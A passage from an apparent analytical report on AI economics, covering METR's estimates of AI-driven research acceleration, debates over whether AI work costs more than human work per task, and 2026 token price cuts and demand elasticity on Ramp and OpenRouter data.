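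The best available measurement of the overall effect is METR's investigation at Anthropic, which found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it.

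Training is only part of a research budget, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a simple formula:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by ten while computing power stays the same, progress becomes only 3.5 times as fast, because the extra researchers have to share the same chips. For a tenfold speed-up, the company would also need ten times the computing power. When Tadepalli accounts for growth in research computing power, AI's share of the acceleration drops below 50%.

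Experiments might limit progress even more strictly than this if they are a weak link, meaning a step in production that limits total output however much the other steps improve. If a research project spends half its time on coding and half on waiting for results, instant coding only makes the project twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that a large rise in Anthropic's code output implies a much smaller rise in research speed, though some of his colleagues disagree.

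Forecasters disagree mainly about whether AI can keep accelerating research without a matching increase in chips. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. He accepts that better AI would use a fixed supply of chips and data more efficiently, but sees too little evidence that the process would continue through many further rounds. His median date for full automation of work is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50% and thinks AI companies will probably fully automate AI research in 2027.

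Tadepalli's formula can illustrate their disagreement. Suppose a doubling in efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, while its computing power for experiments does not change. Research then goes about 1.46 times as fast. If each doubling takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, the doublings will come faster, but if each takes twice as much, they will come more slowly. Discoveries that reduce the computing power experiments need would make acceleration more likely.

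Faster algorithmic progress could have a large effect on an economic ceiling even without a runaway acceleration. If AI doubled the pace of that progress, each year would bring two years of gains, and costs would fall 36-fold a year instead of sixfold. In the cost and value model with saturating value, the best level for a buyer would rise by 1.7 steps a year instead of 0.9, for as long as the faster pace lasted. Davidson wants AI companies to publish more detailed data on their algorithmic progress, which would help outsiders judge whether that pace could last.

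## Is AI work getting dearer relative to human work?

Employers can often choose between an AI model and a person for a task, and they won't pay more for the model unless it is faster or better. Concorde's potential passengers had a similar choice, and most took a slower, cheaper aircraft. For AI, the measure to watch is the cost ratio, which is the cost of having a model complete a task divided by the cost of having a human complete it. If new models could set records only by using far more computation on each task, the cost ratio would rise until nobody would buy the record-setting work.

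The ratio of the cost of AI work to the cost of human work is the closest test of the comparison with travel speed, because inference, like an aircraft's fuel, costs money on every use. The ratio also avoids the need for a natural unit of AI capability, which doesn't exist, because both costs are in dollars.

Toby Ord raised the question in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He pointed out that over about seven years, the largest models grew 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset some of the added cost, but he thought the cost of record performance had probably still risen. That would not make AI work dearer relative to human work if task length grew at the same rate. If models completed tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, the ratio of AI cost to human cost would stay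 the same. If the cost rose fivefold instead, the ratio would grow by two thirds a year, and AI records would, like Formula 1 racing, show "what is possible, but not what is practical".

### Ord's reading of METR's chart

Ord asked METR what its tests had cost. METR replied that its total spending would mislead him, because it runs each model until extra computation stops helping, and sometimes far beyond that point. So Ord used a chart from METR's published GPT-5 results that plots the time horizons of several models against the money spent on each task.

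He defined a model's hourly cost as the spending per task divided by the time horizon the model reaches at that spending, measured in hours of human work. A model that needs $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon has an hourly cost of $10, however quickly it finishes. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. The costs of human engineers lie close to such a line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise steeply at first, then flatten.

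For each model, Ord found the cheapest of these lines that touched its curve. Where they touch, 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by 1%. Extra spending lowers the hourly cost up to that point and raises it beyond. He then marked a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits this second threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Point on the curve | Hourly cost |
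| --- | --- | --- |
| Human engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

At its full horizon, o3 cost nearly three times as much as a person and still failed half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He predicted that practical uses of AI would fall further behind METR's records.

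Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the data. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from the price of o1, an older and particularly expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. The analysis also covers only a few models, and Ord did not fit a trend line or plot hourly cost against release date. Some models did not submit answers until their budget had almost run out, which made their curves look flat while they were still making progress.

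Epoch AI objects that Ord's figures leave out later price falls, since every model he considered was among the best when it came out. Suppose that AI's most advanced work now costs as much as a human's, that this ratio triples every year as AI takes on harder tasks, and that the price of any given task falls fivefold a year once a model can do it. A task that models first manage a year from now would start at three times the human cost and take another eight months to match it. For a task first managed in two years, the wait would be 16 months. The delay would keep growing, as Ord predicted, but what AI can do at human cost would still advance about 60% as fast as what it can do at any price.

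### Longer tasks and more lavish spending

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an AI company's computing bill can rise. Models may take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may use more computation relative to the human cost of the same task. If tasks become ten times longer while AI still costs 3% as much as human labor, the bill for each task rises tenfold, but so does the cost of having a person do it. Only the second kind of increase brings AI closer to costing more than people.

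The post illustrates this with invented curves. At low budgets, a model's horizon grows in proportion to spending, as a person's does, but at higher budgets the returns diminish. A better model can keep growth proportional up to a higher budget, or it can get more out of spending beyond that point. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, although some, such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably also relied on heavier spending.

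McFadyen and colleagues (2026), whom METR (2026) quotes, similarly found that the newer models they tested improved mainly by completing more tasks, and more reliably, and much less by doing the same tasks more efficiently.

### What individual runs cost

In 2026 a critic of Ord's analysis used METR's records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. The critic estimated the cost of each run by multiplying its token count by the average of the model's input and output prices, then divided that by the human cost of the task. For each model, the critic took the median of this ratio across successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times the length of the model's 50% time horizon. The median was about 3% for recent models and did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

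Longer tasks did not have higher cost ratios either. Among successful runs, the ratio fell as tasks got longer, probably because models completed only the long tasks that were cheap for them.

The critic also asked how fast horizons would have grown if companies had spent no more than a fixed share of the human cost on each task. A model's affordable success rate is the chance that it completes a task multiplied by the chance that a successful run stays under that limit. For example, if a model completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 80% of those successes stay under the limit, its affordable success rate is 56%. The affordable horizon is the longest task length at which this rate is at least 50%.

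With no cost limit, the affordable horizon doubled about every three months from 2024 onwards. With limits of a quarter, an eighth and one thirty-second of human cost, it still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. Requiring 80% reliability gave doubling times of 2.8 to 3.1 months. If the trend had depended on heavy spending, the cost limits should have slowed it visibly, but it hardly changed. The tightest limits did exclude some models, so those estimates rest on fewer data points.

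### One task through both methods

The critic's main objection is that Ord divided a cost limit by a time horizon that doesn't match it. Each point on METR's chart gives the horizon a model reaches when no run may cost more than a set limit. That limit has to cover the most expensive successes, which are often on tasks much longer than the horizon.

Suppose a model's runs cost $1 on one-hour tasks, $2 on two-hour tasks and $10 on the few eight-hour tasks it can complete. With a limit of $2 per run, all its eight-hour runs count as failures. Raising the limit to $10 turns some of them into successes, which shifts METR's fitted curve and lengthens the 50% horizon to, say, two hours. Ord's method then divides $10 by two hours to get $5 an hour, although no successful run cost more than $1.25 per hour of human work.

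GPT-5 shows how large the effect can be. The table prices a two-hour software task, for which Ord's engineer would charge $240.

| Method | Cost of the task | Cost per human hour | Cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord's method, original chart | $240 | $120 | 100% |
| Ord's method, the critic's data | $10 or more | $5 or more | 4% or more |
| Median successful run | $1.29 | $0.65 | 0.5% |

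The first drop, from $240 to about $10, comes from better data, as the critic used GPT-5's own token prices instead of estimates from o1. METR (2026) had also revised its set of tasks and raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. The second drop, from $10 to $1.29, comes from counting what successful runs spent instead of what the limit allowed. The $1.29 is the median for tasks of one to two hours, so it is slightly low for a two-hour task.

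Depending on the model, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times higher than the median successful run's. An error that varied so much between models could easily create a false trend or hide a real one.

Ord's method measures how high to set the spending limit to reach METR's published horizon, which a buyer might need to know. But the chart is a poor guide even to that. According to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave each model one large budget and, for smaller budgets, counted any run still unfinished at that amount as a failure. A model told it had a smaller budget might have finished sooner. The critic's evidence on whether AI is becoming more expensive relative to people is considerably stronger, and the $350 figure for o3 is too uncertain to support the idea of an economic ceiling.

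### How far the 3% can be trusted

The token prices are estimates. METR's records don't separate input tokens from output tokens, which usually cost more, so the critic assumed equal numbers of each. The critic also used a price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was twice what Anthropic charged, and substituted the prices of successor models for two others. Providers also charge less for text a model has already processed. These errors could change the ratio of AI cost to human cost by a factor of two or three, but a ratio of 3% would have to be wrong by a factor of 33 for the two costs to be equal.

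An estimate from before Ord's essay supports the same conclusion. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan (2026) asked Rein, a METR researcher, whether models might learn to do a month of human work but at a higher price than the human would charge. Rein said in September 2025 that METR limited recent models to about 8 million tokens per task, which for longer tasks cost at least ten times less than paying an expert. He expected very long tasks to become expensive eventually.

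The human cost is uncertain too. METR says its estimates probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the people it hired knew as little about each project as a new employee would. An employer whose staff already know the code would pay less for human work, which would raise the cost ratio. But METR uses only successful human attempts, so the human cost leaves out failures, as the 3% does. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The ratio also depends on wages. If the model replaces someone who earns $12 an hour instead of $120, a ratio of 3% becomes 30%.

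### Failures and checking

More seriously, the critic's main figure counts only successful runs, although customers also pay for failed ones. One remedy METR describes is to divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If a model succeeds half the time and its failed runs cost as much as its successful ones, the ratio doubles from 3% to 6%. If failed runs cost ten times as much, because the model keeps running until its budget is spent, the ratio reaches 33%.

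When the critic included failed runs, the ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but it barely changed for most other models. A spending limit also caps the cost of failure. If a company stops every run at one thirty-second of the human cost and half the runs succeed, each success costs at most one sixteenth of the human cost, or about 6%.

But a lot of office work needs a person to check which runs succeeded, whereas METR's tasks are scored automatically. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR judged that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. If checking takes 10% of that time, it costs more than three times as much as the computation.

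Suppose a company has 100 two-hour tasks, which its engineers would complete for $24,000. It gives each task to a model with a spending limit of $7.50, 1/32 of the human cost. Engineers then check every result, at 10% of the cost of doing the task themselves, and redo the failures from scratch.

| Success rate | AI runs | Checking | Redoing failures | Total | Share of human-only cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
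| 50% | $750 | $2,400 | $12,000 | $15,150 | 63% |
| 80% | $750 | $2,400 | $4,800 | $7,950 | 33% |
| 95% | $750 | $2,400 | $1,200 | $4,350 | 18% |

At a 50% success rate, the total cost is 63% of the cost of having humans do the work. Free computation would lower that only to 60%, while raising the success rate to 80% would nearly halve it, so the company has good reason to pay more for a more reliable model. If each run cost $240, as Ord's original figures imply for GPT-5, the plan would cost $38,400, so nobody would use it.

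The company could also let the model retry its failures before calling an engineer, but that helps less than the 50% figure suggests. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited retries, engineers would have to do about a third of the work.

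Failures become more expensive on tasks beyond a model's horizon. Ord has suggested elsewhere that the chance of success falls like radioactive decay, so that a model with a 50% chance at its horizon has a 25% chance on tasks twice as long and about 6% on tasks four times as long. If each attempt is independent of the last, then

cost per success, as a share of human cost = (r + k) × 2^(t/H)

where r is the cost ratio for one attempt, k is the cost of checking as a share of the human cost, t is the length of the task and H is the model's time horizon. With r at 3% and k at 10%, a success costs 26% of the human price at the horizon, 52% at twice the horizon and 104% at three times. The model is therefore cheaper than a person for tasks up to almost three times its horizon. Halving the price of computation extends that limit by only about 6%, but doubling the horizon doubles it. The formula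 is too kind to retries, given METR's finding that some tasks defeat GPT-5 every time. But it does show why a longer horizon can be worth far more to a buyer than cheaper tokens.

### Spending more on the same task

At a cost ratio of 3%, companies could spend 33 times as much on each task before AI cost as much as a human. The critic argues that any gains from the extra spending would come on top of the existing trend. But the gains would probably be small, because each extra dollar spent on the same task helps less than the last.

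At Ord's saturation point, 33 times the spending would lengthen the horizon by about 42%. Redwood Research guesses that in fields where answers are easy to check, eight times the spending might double the horizon. At that rate, 33 times the spending would make it about 3.2 times as long. If horizons double every three months, ordinary progress matches the first gain in about six weeks and the second in about five months. Horizons have grown about 17-fold since GPT-5, far more than a 33-fold increase in spending alone would have achieved at either rate.

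Repeated attempts at a task also bring diminishing returns. METR quotes figures showing that AlphaCode, an early programming model, solved almost none of its test problems with one attempt each, more than 15% with 1,000 attempts and more than 30% with a million. Each thousandfold increase in cost therefore added about 15 percentage points. Where no program can check the answers, common methods of choosing the best attempt stop improving after several hundred tries. Longer reasoning has limits too. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, but found only modest gains beyond 5 million.

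### Work without a finish line

The clearest evidence for Ord's view comes from tasks without a passing score. METR (2026) compared models with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500.

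METR then let six models work on the code by themselves, spending up to $10,000 on each run over five days. It measured each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the model and a person would make equal progress. The model makes more progress than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest and cut training time by about 1.5%. The same improvement would have cost about $3,750 in human work, so a full $10,000 run cost well over twice as much. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up was worth adopting. Many of the models' changes were small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs".

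METR compares the pattern to picking apples. A model quickly gathers the fruit it can reach, but running it again doesn't extend its reach. People are slower at first but keep finding ideas that the model can't. On a problem like this, a sensible company would use a model for the first few improvements, then stop paying for computation and switch to people long before the model had matched what people could eventually achieve.

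These dollar figures are rough. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120 if people needed $1,000 for each 1% improvement instead of $2,500, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would waste less. The starting code also contained some AI-written improvements, which left fewer easy gains. The test still shows a change between generations, since the older models stopped finding improvements after spending very little, while the newer ones kept finding them after spending thousands of dollars.

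Newer models could do better again. The Decoder notes that METR's comparison left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 reaches similar performance with 26% fewer steps. Using fewer steps would probably not change the result much by itself, because METR found that cheaper runs would barely change the expenditure horizon or increase the largest speed-up a model could find. To remain worth paying for at larger budgets, a model would have to find improvements that earlier models missed. Opus 5 may be able to, since it scored twice as high as Opus 4.8 on a different test, Frontier-Bench, at a lower cost per task.

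## Will buyers pay for the best model when a cheaper one will do?

Even if a model does a job for 3% of what a person costs, a business may choose a cheaper model instead. Most buyers of AI can use last year's model or a smaller one in place of the newest, much as Concorde's passengers could have flown on a 747. In 2026 many businesses chose the cheaper option. The price that American firms paid per token fell by about two fifths in six months, and by October their total spending on AI had almost stopped growing. These firms may already have all the capability they are willing to pay for, just as most air passengers wouldn't pay to fly faster than 900 km/h. Or the cheaper models may have become so close to the best ones that few firms see a reason to pay extra.

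### What buyers chose in 2025

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied what customers bought on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account, and the researchers collected its published prices and token counts. For Azure, they had records of individual firms' usage from July 2023 to June 2025. They measured capability with an index that combines eight benchmarks. This report gives the index scores out of 100.

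Models with the same score could differ in price by a factor of up to 100. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of equal capability, but their share of tokens on OpenRouter was only about 25% in January 2025, rose to 45% in August and was back at 25% by December. Either the benchmarks don't measure something customers care about, or customers have other reasons to avoid open models, such as privacy concerns or poor support. More capable models also tended to cost more, by about 3.9% for each extra point on the index and about 48% for ten points.

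In December 2025 the top model scored above 70 points, but 90% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 60 or less. Programmers used the most capable models, averaging 51 points, followed by scientific users at 47. Trivia users averaged 37 and translation users 32. Customers who wanted their websites to rank higher in search results paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while translation customers paid $0.17 and legal users $0.16. OpenRouter attracts mostly start-ups and programmers, so its legal users may have little in common with a large law firm.

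Customers did keep moving to better models, though. In January, the median token on OpenRouter came from a model with 30 points, and by the end of the year it came from one with 44. The average price of input tokens stayed close to $1 per million throughout. Since the price of a given capability was falling fast, these customers could have paid much less for the capability they already had, but they chose better models instead.

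Customers sometimes switched to a new model very quickly. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models fell little. But Anthropic usually sold new versions at about the old price, so this switching doesn't show that customers would pay more for a better model.

### How much more do people buy when the price falls?

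The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. When the price falls, total spending rises if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. AI investors often invoke the Jevons paradox, in which a resource gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that they spend more in total. This requires an elasticity above one.

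Buyers' price sensitivity is hard to measure because better models tend to have both higher prices and more users, which can make it look as if customers hardly mind paying more. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sold the same open-weight model on the same day, so differences in price could not reflect differences in the model. A simple comparison gave a price elasticity of 0.55, and their preferred method gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

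The elasticity of 1.11 is for one seller, and the figure for the whole market must be lower. When a seller cuts its price, some of its new customers come from rivals that sell the same model, which adds nothing to total demand. The researchers therefore concluded that price cuts probably don't raise total spending in the short run. They left open whether cuts raise it in the long run, since firms may take a year or more to find new uses for cheaper tokens. The estimate also covers only open-weight models, and OpenRouter's software often chooses the seller for the customer, partly by price.

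The Azure records show that firms rarely matched the model to the task at that time. In a typical month, more than half used only one model. Most of the others sent over 90% of their work to a single model, which suggests they were only trying out the alternatives. OpenRouter's users were less loyal. Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist, reported that most models there lost 60% to 70% of their users within a month.

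### The price cuts of 2026

Companies spent heavily on AI early in the year. Some displayed rankings of the employees who used the most tokens, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an engineer earning $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth. The average price paid per token fell only 6% between January and the end of May, according to YipitData, which tracks usage on cloud services and on OpenRouter.

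Companies then began to watch their bills. Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May, and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, twice the price of its Opus 5. Businesses adopted Fable more slowly than Ramp Economics Lab had expected in *Cracks in the AI thesis*. Ramp supplies corporate cards and payment software to American businesses, so its economists can see what those businesses buy.

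OpenAI, by contrast, lowered the prices of its less capable models. It released GPT-5.6 on 9 July in three versions, with Sol the most capable, Terra in the middle and Luna the cheapest. Three weeks later it cut Luna's price by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and Terra's by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited more efficient software, and adds that cheap Chinese models had put American companies under pressure to justify their prices.

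The savings OpenAI itemised are too small to explain Luna's price cut. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes a 20% reduction in serving costs and a gain of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating tokens, which together would lower costs by roughly 30%. OpenAI must have found other savings or accepted a smaller profit on each token.

### A discount with a comparison group

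OpenRouter sold Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August, and OpenAI's own cuts came on top of that from the fourth day. Sol stayed at full price, so its growth shows roughly how much use of a new OpenAI model would have grown without a discount. The token counts come from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, and the last column is those counts multiplied by the price.

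| Model | Price from 30 July, as a share of launch price | Daily tokens compared with before | Implied daily spending compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Customers clearly respond to price, but Terra and Luna gained mostly at the expense of other models. Their combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that increase came from OpenAI's competitors. If every company had cut its prices as much as OpenAI did, each would have gained far less.

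Prices for both models then doubled on 15 August, when the sale ended and only OpenAI's own cuts remained. Over the next six days, customers used 38% more Terra and Luna tokens per day than the sale's average. Use was probably still climbing in the sale's last days, so the increase from those days may have been smaller. Still, an elasticity estimated from that week alone would have implied that people buy more AI when the price rises. Only about a third of the sale's customers were still using the two models, so those who stayed must have been heavy users.

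On 17 August OpenRouter's customers got Sol at half price too, and their use of it jumped immediately. Many of them had evidently wanted the more capable model but were unwilling to pay full price for it.

### Cheaper tokens and flat spending

In September, Ramp published figures that worried investors. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens, 41% less than the $1.15 they paid in March. Frontier models accounted for 45% of usage, down from about 53% in early August. The top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

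Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, attributed the lower price partly to cuts by AI companies and partly to customers choosing cheaper models. Some employers had stopped giving staff a frontier model by default. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* warns that this threatens developers who rely on businesses spending ever more on the best models.

The price war continued in October, when Anthropic released a small model called Haiku 5.5 and cut prices by 90% to match Luna, according to *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Ramp's October figures in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) show that total AI spending rose only 1.65% from September, while the average price per token fell 21% in a month. If both figures cover the same purchases, token use rose by about 29%. Spending on OpenAI's tokens grew 2.1%, and spending on Anthropic's grew 0.5%.

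But the frontier models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. They accounted for only about 45% of tokens in early September. If Ramp counted the same models in both cases, frontier tokens cost on average about two and a half times as much as others. Spending by the top 1% of firms had also recovered, to a median of $10,200 per employee in October, 9% more than the month before.

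### What the November figures can show

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives a similar picture on a larger scale. Paid token use rose 79% between October and November, and the average price fell 39%. Spending is quantity multiplied by price, so it should have changed by a factor of

1.79 × 0.61 = 1.09

or an increase of 9%. EconoTimes gives 8%, and rounding explains the difference. In October, spending had grown 40%.

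Dividing 79 by 39 would suggest an elasticity of 2, but that method fails for large changes. If a price halves and people buy twice as much, spending stays the same and the elasticity should be 1, yet 100 divided by 50 is 2. Logarithms avoid the problem:

elasticity = ln(1.79) / −ln(0.61) = 0.58 / 0.49 = 1.2

The article doesn't name its data source. OpenRouter is the most likely one, because EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), published two days later, presents OpenRouter's figures as an extension of the earlier ones. OpenRouter's elasticity for the fourth quarter, up to 16 November, is also 1.2, down from 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.6 in the third. In the latest four weeks, token use rose 39% but spending did not grow.

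Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity of demand as falling ever closer to zero, but it is near one in OpenRouter's figures. Growth in spending, not the elasticity, has fallen to about zero. If the elasticity were zero, lower prices would not have led customers to buy any extra tokens.

These numbers don't isolate how buyers respond to price, because the calculation treats all the growth in use as a response to price. Some of that growth would have happened anyway as models improved and companies found new work for them. If token use would have grown 30% in November at unchanged prices, the elasticity was about 0.65 rather than 1.2.

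The same flaw can make the elasticity fall when demand is no weaker. Suppose token use grows 50% in each of two quarters. If prices fall 7% in the first quarter and 29% in the second, the formula gives an elasticity of 5.6 for the first and 1.2 for the second. OpenRouter's decline from 5.5 to 1.2 could therefore come largely from faster price cuts. In this example, the larger price cut would still make spending grow more slowly in the second quarter, which matters a great deal to AI companies.

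*Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports even higher elasticities over a longer period, 4.3 for Ramp's customers and 6.8 for OpenRouter's. His own totals for tokens and spending imply 2.8 and 4.5. The estimates change too much with the method and the dates to be measuring a stable habit of buyers.

Switching between models also distorts the figure. A platform might sell one model at $5 per million tokens and another at 50 cents, and never change either price.

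| | First month | Second month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens at $5 (millions) | 50 | 47 |
| Tokens at $0.50 (millions) | 50 | 132 |
| Total spending | $275 | $301 |
| Average price per million | $2.75 | $1.68 |

Token use rises 79%, the average price falls 39% and spending rises by about 9%, as in the November figures. The formula gives an elasticity of 1.2 even though no individual price has changed.

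The average price paid on OpenRouter seems to have fallen in November 2026 mainly because customers moved to cheap models, such as Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the price of all 374 paid models every day and found that 83% kept the same price all month. The other models had 129 price cuts and 123 rises between them. A large cut to one very popular model could also have lowered the average, since these counts give every model equal weight.

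### Why two sets of figures disagreed in October

If the 40% growth figure for October came from OpenRouter, it was about 24 times Ramp's 1.65% for the same month. The two companies' data cover different buyers. Ramp tracks AI spending, including subscriptions, by a broad group of American businesses. OpenRouter's figures leave out subscriptions, direct purchases from AI companies and the use of customers' own accounts with those companies. A firm that moves $1,000 of monthly work from OpenAI's own service to OpenRouter raises OpenRouter's total by $1,000, but the firm's AI spending stays the same.

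Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* reports that OpenRouter's business is growing 29% a month and that developers use it to move easy and medium-difficulty work to much cheaper models, especially Chinese ones. But only 3.6% of Ramp's businesses used open or Chinese models in September. Token counts alone can make that small group look like the whole market. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) put the token volume for Chinese models at 11.9 times that for American ones in the last week of November.

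Both sources also miss some of the biggest customers. Ramp's cards don't capture contracts that large companies negotiate directly or purchases made through cloud services. Anthropic earns nearly half its revenue through cloud services, according to Tunguz. YipitData's cloud panel includes many customers that each spend over $100 million a year on cloud services.

By mid-November, though, Ramp and OpenRouter agreed that customers were using many more tokens without spending much more.

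### Enough capability, or too many good rivals?

How much extra a buyer will pay for the best model depends on how good the next best one is. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $10 for the best model to review a document and up to $4 for the only alternative. The best model's developer can then charge up to $6 more than the alternative's price. If a rival releases a model whose review is worth $9 to the firm, the premium can't exceed $1, even though the firm still values the best model's review at $10. A premium could therefore shrink because buyers have enough capability or because competitors have caught up.

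Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, gave Kimi 2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, extra training on legal tasks. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* reports that, on 100 tasks from Harvey's benchmark, the tuned model fully completed 15% for $84, while Anthropic's Opus completed 14% for $954.

Both models failed at least 85 tasks out of 100, so lawyers do not yet have all the capability they need. Yet a lawyer choosing between these two for this work would have no reason to pay eleven times as much for Opus. Kimi's one-task lead is too small to show that it is the better model, and a model tuned for legal work may do worse elsewhere.

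Kharazian interprets Ramp's data the same way. He told Roytburg that businesses are willing to pay high prices but compare each model with the others on sale, and that mid-priced models "are also really good." The average price paid for Anthropic's tokens rose when it launched Fable 5, and OpenAI's rose when it launched Sol, but both fell back. A company with a better model can apparently charge more for it until cheaper models get close.

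Anthropic kept its premium for longer than that. Its customers paid nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI's throughout the year up to September, when the averages were 90 cents and 48 cents. Even so, 44.8% of Ramp's businesses were Anthropic customers in October, compared with 40.6% for OpenAI. Part of the price difference comes from the mix of models each company sells, because heavier use of expensive models raises the average. Kharazian thought in September that Anthropic's advantage was "wearing down".

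Fable 5 is better evidence for the view that buyers already have enough capability. It was among the most capable models available, but it cost twice as much as Opus 5, and businesses adopted it more slowly than Ramp expected. Its main competitor was another Anthropic model, so a price war between companies can't fully explain the slow adoption. For many customers, the improvement over Opus was not worth twice the price. This evidence covers only one improvement at one price, though, and use of Sol jumped as soon as its price halved.

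AI companies' revenue suggests that their customers were not yet satisfied, at least up to the summer. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its IPO filings. That was 13.6 times as much as a year earlier, equivalent to growth of 24% a month. According to Tunguz, the company's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which lowered the cost of a task. He takes this as a sign that the price elasticity of demand is well above one. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, so we can't tell from sales alone how much of the growth came from the lower cost.

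In Ramp's data, Anthropic's monthly growth was 0.5% in October, down from 24%. That is a sharp drop, even allowing for the customers that Ramp misses. OpenAI's revenue from businesses grew 32% between June and July, but Roytburg's report suggests that this growth came from taking other companies' customers. If total spending in the market has stalled, companies will increasingly grow by taking revenue from each other.

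Rents for AI chips suggest that total demand for AI is still strong. In November they rose 4.4% for Nvidia's A100, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200, the newest of the three. If customers had enough AI, these rents should have fallen as companies built more data centres. The rents are weaker evidence of demand for the best models, because cheap models and training runs use the same chips.

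Competition therefore explains the falling prices better than satisfied demand does, although some buyers do seem to have all the capability they need. But competition is still a problem, because the sooner cheaper models catch up, the less time developers have to recover the cost of a new one. Concorde's makers never faced this problem, since no cheaper aircraft could carry passengers at nearly the same speed.

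### Which jobs still go to the best model

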